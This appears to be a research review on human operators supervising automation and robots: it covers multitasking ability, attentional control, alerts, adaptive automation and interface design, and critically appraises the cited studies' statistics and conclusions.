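In two studies, with 78 and 207 participants, MacLeod and Notebaert (2023, *The role of performance beliefs*) asked people how well they had controlled their attention in a particular test. Participants' beliefs about this were unrelated to their actual performance. Questionnaire scores on attentional control were correlated with these beliefs but not with performance. Someone who scores high on the questionnaire may therefore be confident about their attention without being any better at controlling it.

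### Which drivers avoided the crash

Schnebelen and colleagues tested abilities separately from driving. They recruited 118 people aged 20 to 60 and excluded five for technical problems or improper manoeuvres. Participants did nine tests of working memory, inhibition (the ability to ignore distractions or cancel a response), switching, planning and visual attention.

In the simulator, the car drove itself at 110 kilometres an hour while participants read moving text on a side screen for about six minutes. Two seconds after the text stopped, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle eight seconds away. Two faster cars were approaching in the left-hand lane, and the first entered the blind spot three seconds after the alert. Drivers therefore had about five seconds to notice it and judge its speed. They could merge between the fast cars, slow down and let both pass,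 or stop.

Hardly any test distinguished successful drivers from unsuccessful ones by itself. Successful drivers remembered longer sequences in the Corsi task, but were *slower* to cancel a response. Neither difference would remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Schnebelen and colleagues then looked for the combination of measures that best predicted success. The chosen model used five:

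| Measure | Size of one standard deviation | Chance of avoiding a crash if this measure is one standard deviation higher and the chance was 50% before |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial working memory (Corsi task) | 2 levels | 61% |
| Following a moving ball with a mouse | 8.9 percentage points | 59% |
| Distance driven per year | 17,584 km | 55% |
| Ignoring distracting arrows | 2.8 percentage points | 41% |
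| Cancelling a response | 39 ms faster | 40% |

The model correctly classified 80 of the 113 drivers (71 percent). Predicting that every driver would succeed would have been correct for 63 (56 percent).

Even this improvement may be overstated. The researchers compared all 32,767 possible combinations of the 15 measures, so some would have fitted well by chance. They also shuffled the five chosen measures 10,000 times and never matched the original result. But they apparently didn't repeat the search for the best combination each time, so this check doesn't rule out that the chosen combination fitted well by chance. The model needs to be tested on new drivers before anyone uses it to decide who may drive or supervise a vehicle.

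Working memory is the most plausible predictor, because drivers had to understand the traffic around them in a few seconds. After the drive, participants marked the vehicles they remembered on a plan of the road, and those who had avoided a crash scored higher for situation awareness. However, a crash or a narrow escape could have changed what they remembered.

It is more surprising that better inhibition was associated with more crashes. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that people with strong inhibition ignored the road to concentrate on the text, then found it hard to turn their attention away from it. In an earlier study with a similar scenario, some drivers kept looking at the side screen after the text had ended. Eye tracking could show whether people with strong inhibition do this more often. Until that is tested, chance is a reasonable alternative explanation.

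Avoiding a collision also didn't always take the same skill. Of the 63 drivers who avoided one, 41 stopped or slowed down a lot and let both fast cars pass, while 22 merged between them. Merging takes good timing, but a cautious driver with an average memory could avoid a collision by braking.

A 2022 study by Peng and colleagues, as described by Schnebelen and colleagues, suggests that the ability that helps most depends on what the driver is doing. Without a second task, drivers with more working memory steered more steadily after taking over, but with a spoken second task, the steadier drivers were those better at switching between tasks. The 2025 result fits this, since drivers had stopped reading before the alert and didn't have to switch away from it. A driver in the middle of a text message might depend more on the ability to switch.

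### Who benefits from automation in air traffic control

Researchers at the University of Western Australia measured multitasking ability directly and asked whether it affects how much people gain from automation. In *One size fits one*, a presentation for the Australian army, Greenwell-Barnden, Bender and colleagues used a score for what performance on different laboratory tasks has in common. This score should leave out skills that help with only one of the tasks.

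Participants then controlled simulated air traffic, with or without automation designed to help with multitasking. They accepted aircraft entering their sector, handed off those leaving it, and looked for conflicts, in which two aircraft would come too close. They also answered questions that tested their awareness of the traffic, such as which of four aircraft was at the same altitude as another.

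Multitasking ability affected how much the automation helped people accept and hand off aircraft. Greenwell-Barnden and colleagues suggest that capable operators may not need automation, which implies that weaker multitaskers gained more from it. Multitasking ability also predicted conflict detection and situation awareness, but the automation improved neither, whatever the person's ability.

Automation could hide differences between operators. If two people process routine aircraft equally fast with automated help, their supervisor may think they are equally good, even if one is much better at noticing that two aircraft are on a collision course. The same could happen with delivery robots if software handles routine alerts and a company judges its operators by the number of deliveries they complete.

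Greenwell-Barnden and colleagues argue that earlier studies couldn't show why an ability affected how much people gained from automation, because the automation didn't help with the ability the researchers had measured. For example, if software plans routes and the test measures memory, it's hard to explain why people with good memories gain more or less from the software. The explanation is easier to test when the automation helps with the measured ability.

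In the doctoral thesis *Less is More*, Greenwell-Barnden (2023) extended this approach to mental workload. The thesis dealt with "low-degree" automation, which leaves most decisions to the person. *How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust* (2026) again uses simulated air traffic control. It examines the benefits and drawbacks for people with different multitasking abilities when they supervise automation that makes mistakes.

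Weak multitaskers who benefit most from the software while it works may also lose the most when it fails, because they have less spare attention to notice the failure. Strong multitaskers could also lose a lot if they have stopped checking the software because it is usually reliable. Averaging results across all operators would hide both patterns.

In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), people chose which simulated uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission, with advice from software that gave them no, some or a lot of insight into its reasoning. The extra information helped people with a high capacity for controlling attention use the advice more accurately, but it did not help people with a low capacity. Reading an explanation takes attention, so explanations may do little for an operator who is already short of attention. Software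 that takes over part of the work seems more likely to help such a person.

### Spatial ability and an intermediary for robots

A US Army experiment with simulated robots found that some operators gained situation awareness when a software agent did part of their job. In *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013) had 30 people supervise a convoy of their own crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone. Participants kept the vehicles the right distance apart and changed the route when a report or an obstacle required it, while also watching camera views for armed people and vehicles.

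An agent called RoboLeader gave no help in one mission and kept the vehicles correctly spaced in another. In a third, it also suggested new routes, which the operator could accept or change. The screen went blank five times during each mission while the operator answered a question about the situation, as in Endsley's method.

| | No help | Spacing only | Spacing and routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats spotted | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
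| Awareness questions correct | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |

Both kinds of help clearly increased the number of threats people spotted and lowered their workload. The overall rise in awareness was small enough to be due to chance.

Wright and colleagues then divided participants into two equal groups according to a spatial orientation test, which measures how well people can imagine facing another way. Without RoboLeader, participants with good orientation answered 84 percent of the awareness questions correctly, compared with 57 percent for those with poor orientation. With RoboLeader, the group with poor orientation nearly caught up, while the other group's awareness did not improve.

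The agent probably helped by giving people less to work out on the map. Participants spent 37 percent of the mission looking at the map without help and 19 percent with automatic spacing, which left more time for the camera views. Someone who finds it hard to relate a map to a camera view would gain most from having to do it less often.

However, each mission had only five questions, so the gap of 27 percentage points amounts to 1.3 questions. Scores on a second spatial test, in which people judged whether two drawings could show the same cube, had no clear relation to awareness. Perhaps supervising robots depends on orientation but not on the ability to recognise cubes. But the study compared several traits with several outcomes in only 30 people, and a few such comparisons will look convincing by chance.

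People with good orientation spotted the most threats when RoboLeader handled only the spacing. When it also suggested routes, they did no better than people with poorer orientation. *Human-automation interaction for multiple robot control* (Wright, Chen and Barnes, 2018) describes signs of complacency at the highest level of help in a similar convoy task. The extra help may have made capable operators less engaged, but the drop in spotted threats doesn't by itself show the cause.

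Practice may also explain some of the differences. The thirteen participants who often played action video games scored higher for awareness than the rest and looked at the drone's camera more often. An employer who selects people by a spatial test alone might overlook operators who could learn to use the cameras better.

### Attentional control and unreliable alerts

Wright and colleagues also concluded that people with high self-rated attentional control benefited from more automation, while those with low self-rated control struggled at every level. This conclusion rests mainly on participants' pupil size, since pupils tend to widen with mental effort. As automation increased, pupils got smaller in people with high self-rated control but stayed about the same size in those with low self-rated control.

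The evidence is weak. This difference in pattern could easily be due to chance, and the two groups gave similar workload ratings. Wright and colleagues note that people with high control did not improve more in performance, despite the apparent drop in their effort. It's also unclear why the pupils of people with low control didn't change size. Wright and colleagues suggest that these people were already working at full capacity. But their pupils were smaller than the other group's in every mission, which could equally mean they were making less effort throughout.

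An earlier RoboLeader experiment had found that people with high self-rated control reported lower workload. The 2013 experiment did not repeat this finding.

In Chen and Terrence's Army study, *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (2008), participants acted as gunner and robot operator at the same time, helped by a target alerting system that was prone to either false alarms or misses. False alarms harmed performance more in people with high self-rated attentional control, and misses harmed it more in people with low self-rated control.

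The two groups probably differed because they relied on the alerts to different extents. After repeated false alarms, people who are confident in their attention may start ignoring all alerts, including correct ones. People who doubt their attention may wait for the system to alert them and overlook whatever it misses. If so, confidence matters more than ability, which fits the finding that the questionnaire measures what people believe about their attention.

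Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011), in *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, found that attentional control affected how well people multitasked while supervising several simulated ground robots. The effect was strongest in the secondary tasks of communicating and watching gauges. So the Army's questionnaire may help predict how people work with robots even if it doesn't measure attentional control itself. Confident people might, for example, keep trying at the secondary tasks for longer. A study that gave operators both the questionnaire and a test of attention could show whether attentional control explains the result.

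A company that used the questionnaire to choose operators for a system with many false alarms might pick the people most likely to ignore the alarms. Applicants could also easily guess which answers would get them the job.

### Strategy as well as capacity

People with the same capacity can still divide their attention differently. Some psychologists distinguish a stable setting from a flexible one. In the stable setting, a person concentrates on one goal and shuts out everything else, including things that matter. In the flexible setting, the person switches readily between goals but gets distracted more often.

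Researchers can encourage a stable or flexible setting by changing how a game rewards people. In simple simulated flight tasks, people in the stable setting did better at their top-priority task and worse at the others than people in the flexible setting. In *Always in (partner) action?*, Stasch, Mack and Hilla (2025) had 42 people do a version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery in one of the two settings, first alone and then in pairs. They conclude that working with a partner may improve performance, but only when people are in a suitable setting.

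People did everything by hand in the earlier flight tasks, and automation could change which setting is better. If software reliably pumps the fuel, a pilot can concentrate on flying and lose little by ignoring the tanks. If the software sometimes fails without warning, the pilot may not notice until a tank is empty, so a flexible setting should work better. This is an inference from how the settings affect manual tasks. To test it, researchers would have to vary the setting and the software's reliability separately and record how quickly people notice failures.

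The same reasoning would explain why drivers with strong inhibition had more crashes. They had agreed to concentrate on the text, and doing so was harmless for six minutes, until they had to take over from the car.

Strategy can also make up for limited working memory. In experiments with an interrupted navigation task, interruptions hurt people with low working memory capacity more than people with high capacity. But the low-capacity group did as well as the high-capacity group when they memorised the route in a way more typical of that group. An operator who keeps forgetting what each robot was doing might therefore need a better method, such as noting the next expected problem before looking away, more than a better memory.

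### How well people judge their own multitasking

In a 2013 study of University of Utah students by David Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, about 70 percent thought they were better than average at multitasking. The students who multitasked most in daily life also rated their ability higher, but they tended to score lower on a test in which they remembered letters while checking sums. Liking multitasking or doing it often is therefore poor evidence of being good at it.

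The Utah researchers treated the letters-and-sums test as a measure of multitasking ability, while others use it to measure working memory capacity. Students' opinions were a poor guide to their scores on the test, but this result doesn't show how well they would have supervised robots or handled messages while driving.

A few people seem to multitask without performing worse. In 2010, Jason Watson and David Strayer reported on 200 people who drove in a simulator while memorising words and checking sums over a hands-free phone. Most people got worse at driving, at the phone task or at both. Five of the 200, or 2.5 percent, did not, and Watson and Strayer called them "supertaskers". Their simulations suggested that chance alone would produce fewer such people.

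Five people is a very small sample, and the study selected them for doing well on one occasion. They were probably partly lucky, and people selected this way tend to do a little worse next time. Retesting the same five would show how stable the ability is, and testing a large new group would show how common it is.

If the same percentages held for operators, a company with 40 of them would have one supertasker and 28 people who thought they were above average at multitasking. Asking for volunteers to supervise more robots would therefore be a bad way to find the supertasker.

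People may judge themselves more accurately when they have experience with the actual task. *Individual differences in higher-level cognitive abilities do not predict overconfidence* (2019) compared people's estimates of their own awareness during a demanding air traffic control simulation with their scores on a test of it. People were less overconfident than in earlier studies with simpler laboratory tasks. The proposed explanation is that a changing task gives people frequent feedback on their performance.

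Neither working memory nor attentional control clearly predicted who was overconfident. Impulsive people were more overconfident, and a study from Utah similarly found that impulsive students multitasked more. An employer therefore could not learn from a memory test whether an operator knows the limits of their awareness.

The lack of a link between working memory and overconfidence is a little surprising, because overconfidence is calculated by subtracting people's test scores from their ratings of their own awareness. Someone who thinks they are 70 percent aware is overconfident by 20 points if they score 50 on the test, and underconfident by 10 if they score 80. Anything that improves awareness should therefore lower overconfidence, unless people also rate their awareness higher. Perhaps people with better memories did so, or perhaps memory made little difference to awareness in this task.

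### Overconfidence and felt control

Overconfidence could make operators feel more in control without making them more aware of what the machines are doing. This is an inference, because none of the studies described here measured overconfidence, sense of control and performance on awareness tests in the same people.

An operator who can't watch every robot has to rely on expectations about the ones they aren't watching. Suppose two operators each last looked at a robot five minutes ago. One doubts their ability to keep track of twenty robots, so they want to look again. The other assumes they would have noticed any trouble, so they feel in control of the robot and keep answering messages. Both know equally little about the robot at this point, but if the confident operator checks less often, they will soon know less than the doubtful one.

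Good results could reinforce operators' sense of control, because people judge their control partly by whether things are going well. Reliable robots usually do well whether or not anyone is watching, so operators could see each successful delivery as evidence of their own skill, even though it is due mostly to the software. In the air traffic simulation, frequent feedback seems to have limited overconfidence. Operators of a delivery fleet that rarely needs help get far less feedback about whether they would have noticed a problem.

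There are also reasons to doubt that the effect is large. In the virtual-hand experiment described earlier, people seemed to rely less on general expectations when their memory was full, so confidence might influence feelings of control less in a busy operator than in a relaxed one. People's general beliefs about their own agency also correlated only weakly with momentary measures of it. The small study of telepresence robots found no clear link between people's locus of control and their preferred way of steering, although it did not test whether locus of control affected how much control they felt.

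To test directly whether overconfidence in multitasking increases people's sense of control, researchers could first measure participants' multitasking ability and ask them to estimate it. Participants would then supervise simulated robots and, whenever the simulation paused, rate their control over each one and answer awareness questions. If those who overestimated their ability gave higher control ratings than others with the same number of correct answers, overconfidence would be the likely reason. The researchers could then tell some participants their actual multitasking scores and see whether this changed how in control they felt, how often they checked the robots, or both.

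## Displays, alerts and adaptive automation for busy supervisors

Employers may find it easier to change the interface than to find operators who multitask well. Someone who supervises twenty delivery robots while answering customers' messages could wear a vest that vibrates when a robot needs help, hand the messages to software during busy periods, or get a screen for editing a robot's route. For each option, an employer needs to know whether the operator feels more in control and knows more about what the robots are doing, and how much worse they answer messages. Researchers rarely measure all three in one experiment. Of the systems described below, SHRIMP most clearly raised people's sense of control, but it was tested on people who had no other task.

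### Alerts that hide other events

An alert about one robot can make an operator miss other changes. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) reports a preliminary experiment in which 16 people supervised a simulated drone and ground robot and pressed a key whenever an icon on their map moved. They spotted 35 percent of the moves that happened while they were identifying the drone's targets, but only 13 percent of those when the ground robot had stopped and its status bar was flashing.

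The flash may have drawn their eyes from the map at the crucial moment, but so could having to open the robot's camera view and decide what it should do next. A 2004 experiment that Parasuraman and colleagues cite suggests it was the flash, because participants spotted 79 percent of icon moves, but only 37 percent when a window closed on the screen at the same time.

According to multiple resource theory, an alert that people feel or hear should interfere less with reading than a flash on the screen. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a vibrating vest on 18 people who watched a simulated self-driving car or drone. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles closed in on it, and participants reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order. The vest vibrated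 for one second at a spot that matched each vehicle's direction. For the drone, vibrations on the chest or stomach also showed whether the approaching vehicle was above or below.

Participants used the screens alone, the vest with the screens switched off, or both. They rated their awareness on SART, whose scores fall when a situation feels more demanding. Each item was rated on a ten-point scale, so scores could range from −23 to 67.

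| | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated awareness, car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Self-rated awareness, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX), car | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX), drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

Across the two vehicles, people rated their awareness clearly higher with the vest, whether or not the screens were on. Their workload did not clearly change, but with 18 people the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so it might have missed a smaller increase.

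Oddly, people felt more aware with the vest alone than with the screens alone. The published averages suggest this was largely because the situation seemed less demanding, as a street probably does to someone who can't see it. With the drone, lower ratings of demand accounted for 3.3 of the 5.5 points gained from the vest alone, and better understanding accounted for only 2.0. People may also have known more about the hazards, since the vest signalled directly what they would otherwise have had to piece together from four camera views.

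The accuracy of participants' hazard reports could settle this, but Wang and colleagues did not publish it. The vest also received every hazard's location from the simulator, so it never missed one. With real sensors it would sometimes miss hazards, and an operator who had come to rely on it might assume the way was clear when it gave no alert.

### The cost to the other task

Participants in the vest experiment had no other task, so their workload ratings can't show whether the alerts would disrupt one. In *Enhancing the Supervision of Out-of-View Robots*, Kassem, Shahu and colleagues (2023) had 26 people in virtual reality solve arithmetic problems as a second task while supervising a robot they couldn't see. Participants worked with and without feedback through several senses, and with and without a screen that showed what the robot was doing.

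Both kinds of support helped people work with the robot but made their arithmetic worse, while their mental load stayed about the same. The support seems to have moved their attention from the sums to the robot without reducing the total work. People found the combination of feedback and screen most helpful, so an employer who only asked operators which version they liked could easily miss the decline in their arithmetic.

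Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the two tasks. Suppose a second screen saves one robot a ten-minute wait each hour but delays 40 messages by 15 seconds each. The two delays add up to the same time, but a robot waiting ten minutes on a tram crossing is much worse than 40 customers each waiting 15 seconds longer for an answer.

People who leave a software agent to operate their computer face a similar problem. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 people who did arithmetic while such an agent filled in a spreadsheet. The Sidekick tool is a small window that shows a one-sentence summary, a screenshot and a colour indicating the agent's progress, and it replays what the agent has done when the user returns to the agent's work. People multitasked better with Sidekick than when they worked alone, read the agent's messages in a chat, or had text at the edge of the screen.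 The improvement was in the spreadsheet work, and their arithmetic did not suffer. Perhaps Sidekick avoided the problem that Kassem and colleagues found because glancing at a colour takes less attention than watching a robot, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

### How adaptive automation works

Better alerts still leave the operator with all the work. Software could take over some of it, but if it did so all the time, the operator might get bored and stop following the robots. Adaptive automation is meant to avoid both problems by changing the operator's share of the work as their load changes:

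1. The software estimates the operator's load.
2. If the load rises above an upper limit, the software takes over a task or offers to do so.
3. If the load falls below a lower limit, the software hands the task back.

The two limits keep the task from switching repeatedly between the operator and the software. Suppose an operator's load is 70 out of 100, and taking away the messages reduces it to 50. With a single limit of 60, the software would take the messages, hand them straight back, and then take them again. If the software instead returns the messages only when the load falls below a lower limit of 40, it keeps them until the robots need less attention.

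The first step in adaptive automation, detecting when the operator is overloaded, is also the hardest. Bodily signals such as heart rate and pupil size are noisy and differ from person to person. Poor performance may reveal an overload only after the operator has missed something. The software can instead calculate load from the tasks under way, but then it treats an expert and a beginner alike. It can also respond to particular events, such as three robots stopping at once, but only if the designers anticipated them.

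### Help triggered by missed changes

In their main experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues used people's performance to trigger the automation. Another 16 people did five-minute missions in which they identified the drone's targets, dealt with the ground robot's stops, answered radio calls and watched the map for changes. In one condition they did everything themselves. In a second, software began identifying the targets halfway through every mission. In the third, the adaptive condition, it did so only if the person had missed too many of the first four map changes, with a threshold of 50 percent.

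| | No help | Help in every mission | Adaptive help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes spotted, second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions correct, second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of help raised awareness and lowered workload. They also helped people answer more radio calls correctly, so here the other task improved along with supervision. Adaptive help was clearly better than help given in every mission on all these measures except the awareness questions, where the difference could be due to chance.

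In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people had almost exactly the same help in the adaptive condition as in the condition where everyone got help. The software came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, including all the harder ones, and at the same point as in the other condition. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that adaptive help works better because people get it when they need it, but the choice of whom to help can explain very little of the difference between the conditions. That difference may be due to chance or to some unreported difference in procedure. The evidence that having help is better than having none is much stronger.

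Four map changes are also too few for a reliable trigger. If the software helps anyone who spots fewer than two of the four, a person who usually notices half of all changes would get help about 31 percent of the time. Someone who notices only a quarter would get no help about 26 percent of the time. Counting more changes would be more accurate, but an overloaded operator would wait longer for help.

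The software never handed the targets back, so the experiment tested only the first two steps of the loop. Handing work back may be riskier, because the operator has to resume a task they have stopped following.

### Choosing the handover or having it imposed

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, describes a US Army laboratory's 2025 test of a complete adaptive automation system on 24 military aviators. The aviators used a version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simplified cockpit with four simultaneous tasks. Instead of measuring their workload, the software looked up an estimate for the current combination of tasks in a model that covered 192 combinations. It then chose the task whose transfer to automation should help most.

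With voluntary handover, a switch changed colour to suggest automating a task or taking it back, and the aviator decided. With forced handover, the software moved the task and the aviator couldn't overrule it. Vogl and colleagues also varied whether the aviators could see the software's reasoning. When they could, a panel showed the estimated load and the limits and let them adjust some of the rules.

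Each aviator completed a ten-minute session with every combination. The simulation froze from time to time for questions at Endsley's three levels. These are the average scores out of 100, followed by the workload ratings:

| | Hidden, forced | Hidden, voluntary | Visible, forced | Visible, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 62 | 51 | 66 | 60 |
| Understanding | 70 | 85 | 57 | 82 |
| Foreseeing | 21 | 36 | 72 | 54 |
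| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Voluntary handover raised understanding by about 20 points and lowered noticing by about 8. Part of the gain in understanding probably comes from a question that asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round. People who had worked the switches themselves would remember that more easily. Operators do need to know this, since someone who thinks the software is answering messages won't answer them, but a correct answer doesn't show that they understood the rest of the situation better. Deciding about each suggestion may have taken attention from the instruments, which would explain why they noticed less.

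Vogl and colleagues conclude that showing the reasoning increased workload and made it harder to foresee what came next, so they recommend hiding it during demanding flying. Their averages mostly contradict this. The score for foreseeing what came next rose from about 29 to 63 when the reasoning was visible, and the scores for multitasking efficiency and for watching the warning lights also improved. Workload ratings hardly changed. Only the score for understanding was lower, at about 70 compared with 78. Unless the published averages are wrong, the recommendation has little support.

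Forced handover seems to have taken up more of the aviators' attention. They looked at the automated fuel task about twice as much when the software had imposed the change. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as a lack of trust, but people who can lose or regain a task at any moment also have to keep checking whether they are responsible for it.

Forced handover reduces actual control and presumably the sense of control too, but the aviators did not rate how much control they felt. A few questions about this after each session would have been easy to add.

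Voluntary handover works only if people accept help at the right time. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied this in 17 aviators using similar software. The aviators were more likely to follow a prompt to automate when they rated their workload higher. But they used automation about as much when it was 70 percent reliable as when it was 90 percent reliable. Each trial lasted only five minutes, so they may not have had time to notice the difference.

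Greater use of the automation was associated with better task scores but not with lower workload ratings. The aviators may have kept checking the automation's work, or used the attention they saved to do the remaining tasks better. Their stated trust in the automation did not predict how much they used it, so an employer can't tell from a trust questionnaire whether operators will accept help when they need it.

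### Editing a robot's plan

People can also keep some control by changing a robot's plan before it acts. Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SHRIMP* with 35 people who planned kitchen tasks for a pair of robot arms, such as setting a table or pouring a snack into a bowl. Participants typed an instruction, which a language model turned into a plan, and could watch a simulation before running the plan on the real arms.

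Everyone used three versions of the system. In the first they couldn't see the plan and could only rewrite the instruction. In the second they saw a list of the main steps. In the full version they could also open each step, replay it by itself, and change details such as where the robot should put a cup.

On a five-point scale with items such as "The system let me be in control of what I did", people averaged 3.15 when they couldn't see the plan and 3.50 with the full version, which let them see and edit the plan and replay single steps. Scores when people could only see the steps did not clearly differ from either. Schroder and colleagues conclude that people need both to see and to edit the plan. This is plausible, but the full version added several features at once, so replaying steps could have contributed as much as editing them.

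Average workload was also higher with the full version, at 37.9 compared with 29.9 when people only viewed the plan. This may be partly because they chose to revise their plans more often, 6.9 times on average instead of 3.8. One participant wanted to check the robot's response at every step and said this slowed them down.

When each task was analyzed separately, the rise in workload was clear only for clearing the table, the easiest of the three, where the automatic plan often needed no correction. Editing may also have raised workload in the harder tasks, because only about a dozen people did each task, too few to rule this out.

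Editing gave people more actual control over details, but they did not complete the tasks more successfully. Each task had only three parts, so the success score may have been too coarse to show an improvement. People rated the robot's behaviour as clearer with the full version than when the plan was hidden, but Schroder and colleagues did not test whether people could predict what the robot would do.

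For someone supervising several robots, the timing of the extra work probably matters more than the amount. An operator can edit a delivery route in a quiet moment before the robot leaves. If the robot is already blocking a pavement, editing takes attention away from the other robots when the operator has the least to spare. A sensible interface might show the main steps and hide the detailed controls until the operator asks for them, much as Schroder and colleagues recommend.

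### Reassurance without information

An interface can make people feel in control without giving them useful information. In one of the steering experiments described earlier, people felt more in control when software improved their results by ignoring many of their commands. A display full of green lights could similarly make an operator feel in control, even if the lights only showed that the robots were switched on.

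Sidekick's window could give users false confidence even though it isn't designed to mislead them. A second AI model compares screenshots to judge whether each of the agent's actions worked, and the window turns yellow only after more than three errors in a row. If the model mistakes wrong numbers in a spreadsheet for right ones, the window stays green as the mistakes accumulate, which gives the user a good reason not to look.

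A display that reassures operators may improve their work overall, because time spent checking reliable robots takes attention away from the messages. But this depends on the robots staying reliable, and a display that doesn't reflect their condition won't warn the operator when they become unreliable.

Average ratings of felt control can't distinguish a reassuring display from an informative one. An operator who learns that a robot is stuck *should* feel less in control of it. Suppose an operator supervises twenty robots, two of which are in trouble, and rates their control over each one from 1 to 7. Three displays might produce these averages:

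| | 18 robots working well | 2 robots in trouble | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old display | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.98 |
| Reassuring display | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.99 |
| Informative display | 6.0 | 3.5 | 5.75 |

The reassuring display has the highest average rating, but only the informative one lets the operator sense which robots need help. Researchers should ask operators about each machine separately, then compare the ratings with that machine's actual condition.

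They also need to test what people know. The aviators' SART ratings did not clearly differ between voluntary and forced handover, but their scores on the understanding questions differed by about 20 points. Self-ratings can therefore miss a large difference in tested knowledge. This is a good reason to be cautious about the vibrating vest, because only SART ratings showed its benefit.

Such a test should include some faults that the display fails to report. If the alerts never fail, someone who only waits for them will look as well informed as someone who follows the robots. Researchers should time the response from the moment the fault begins. They should also score the second task both alone and during supervision, to check whether faster responses to robots come with slower answers to customers.

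The most direct way to test whether status lights make supervisors feel in control even when the lights are inaccurate would be to use a fake display. In a simulation, one group could use a panel whose lights follow the robots' condition, while another uses an identical panel whose lights change at random times but are green just as often. If both groups feel equally in control, the lights don't have to be accurate to raise that feeling. If the group with the real panel also finds stuck robots no faster, the panel doesn't improve their awareness either, and operators would be better off with the extra screen space.
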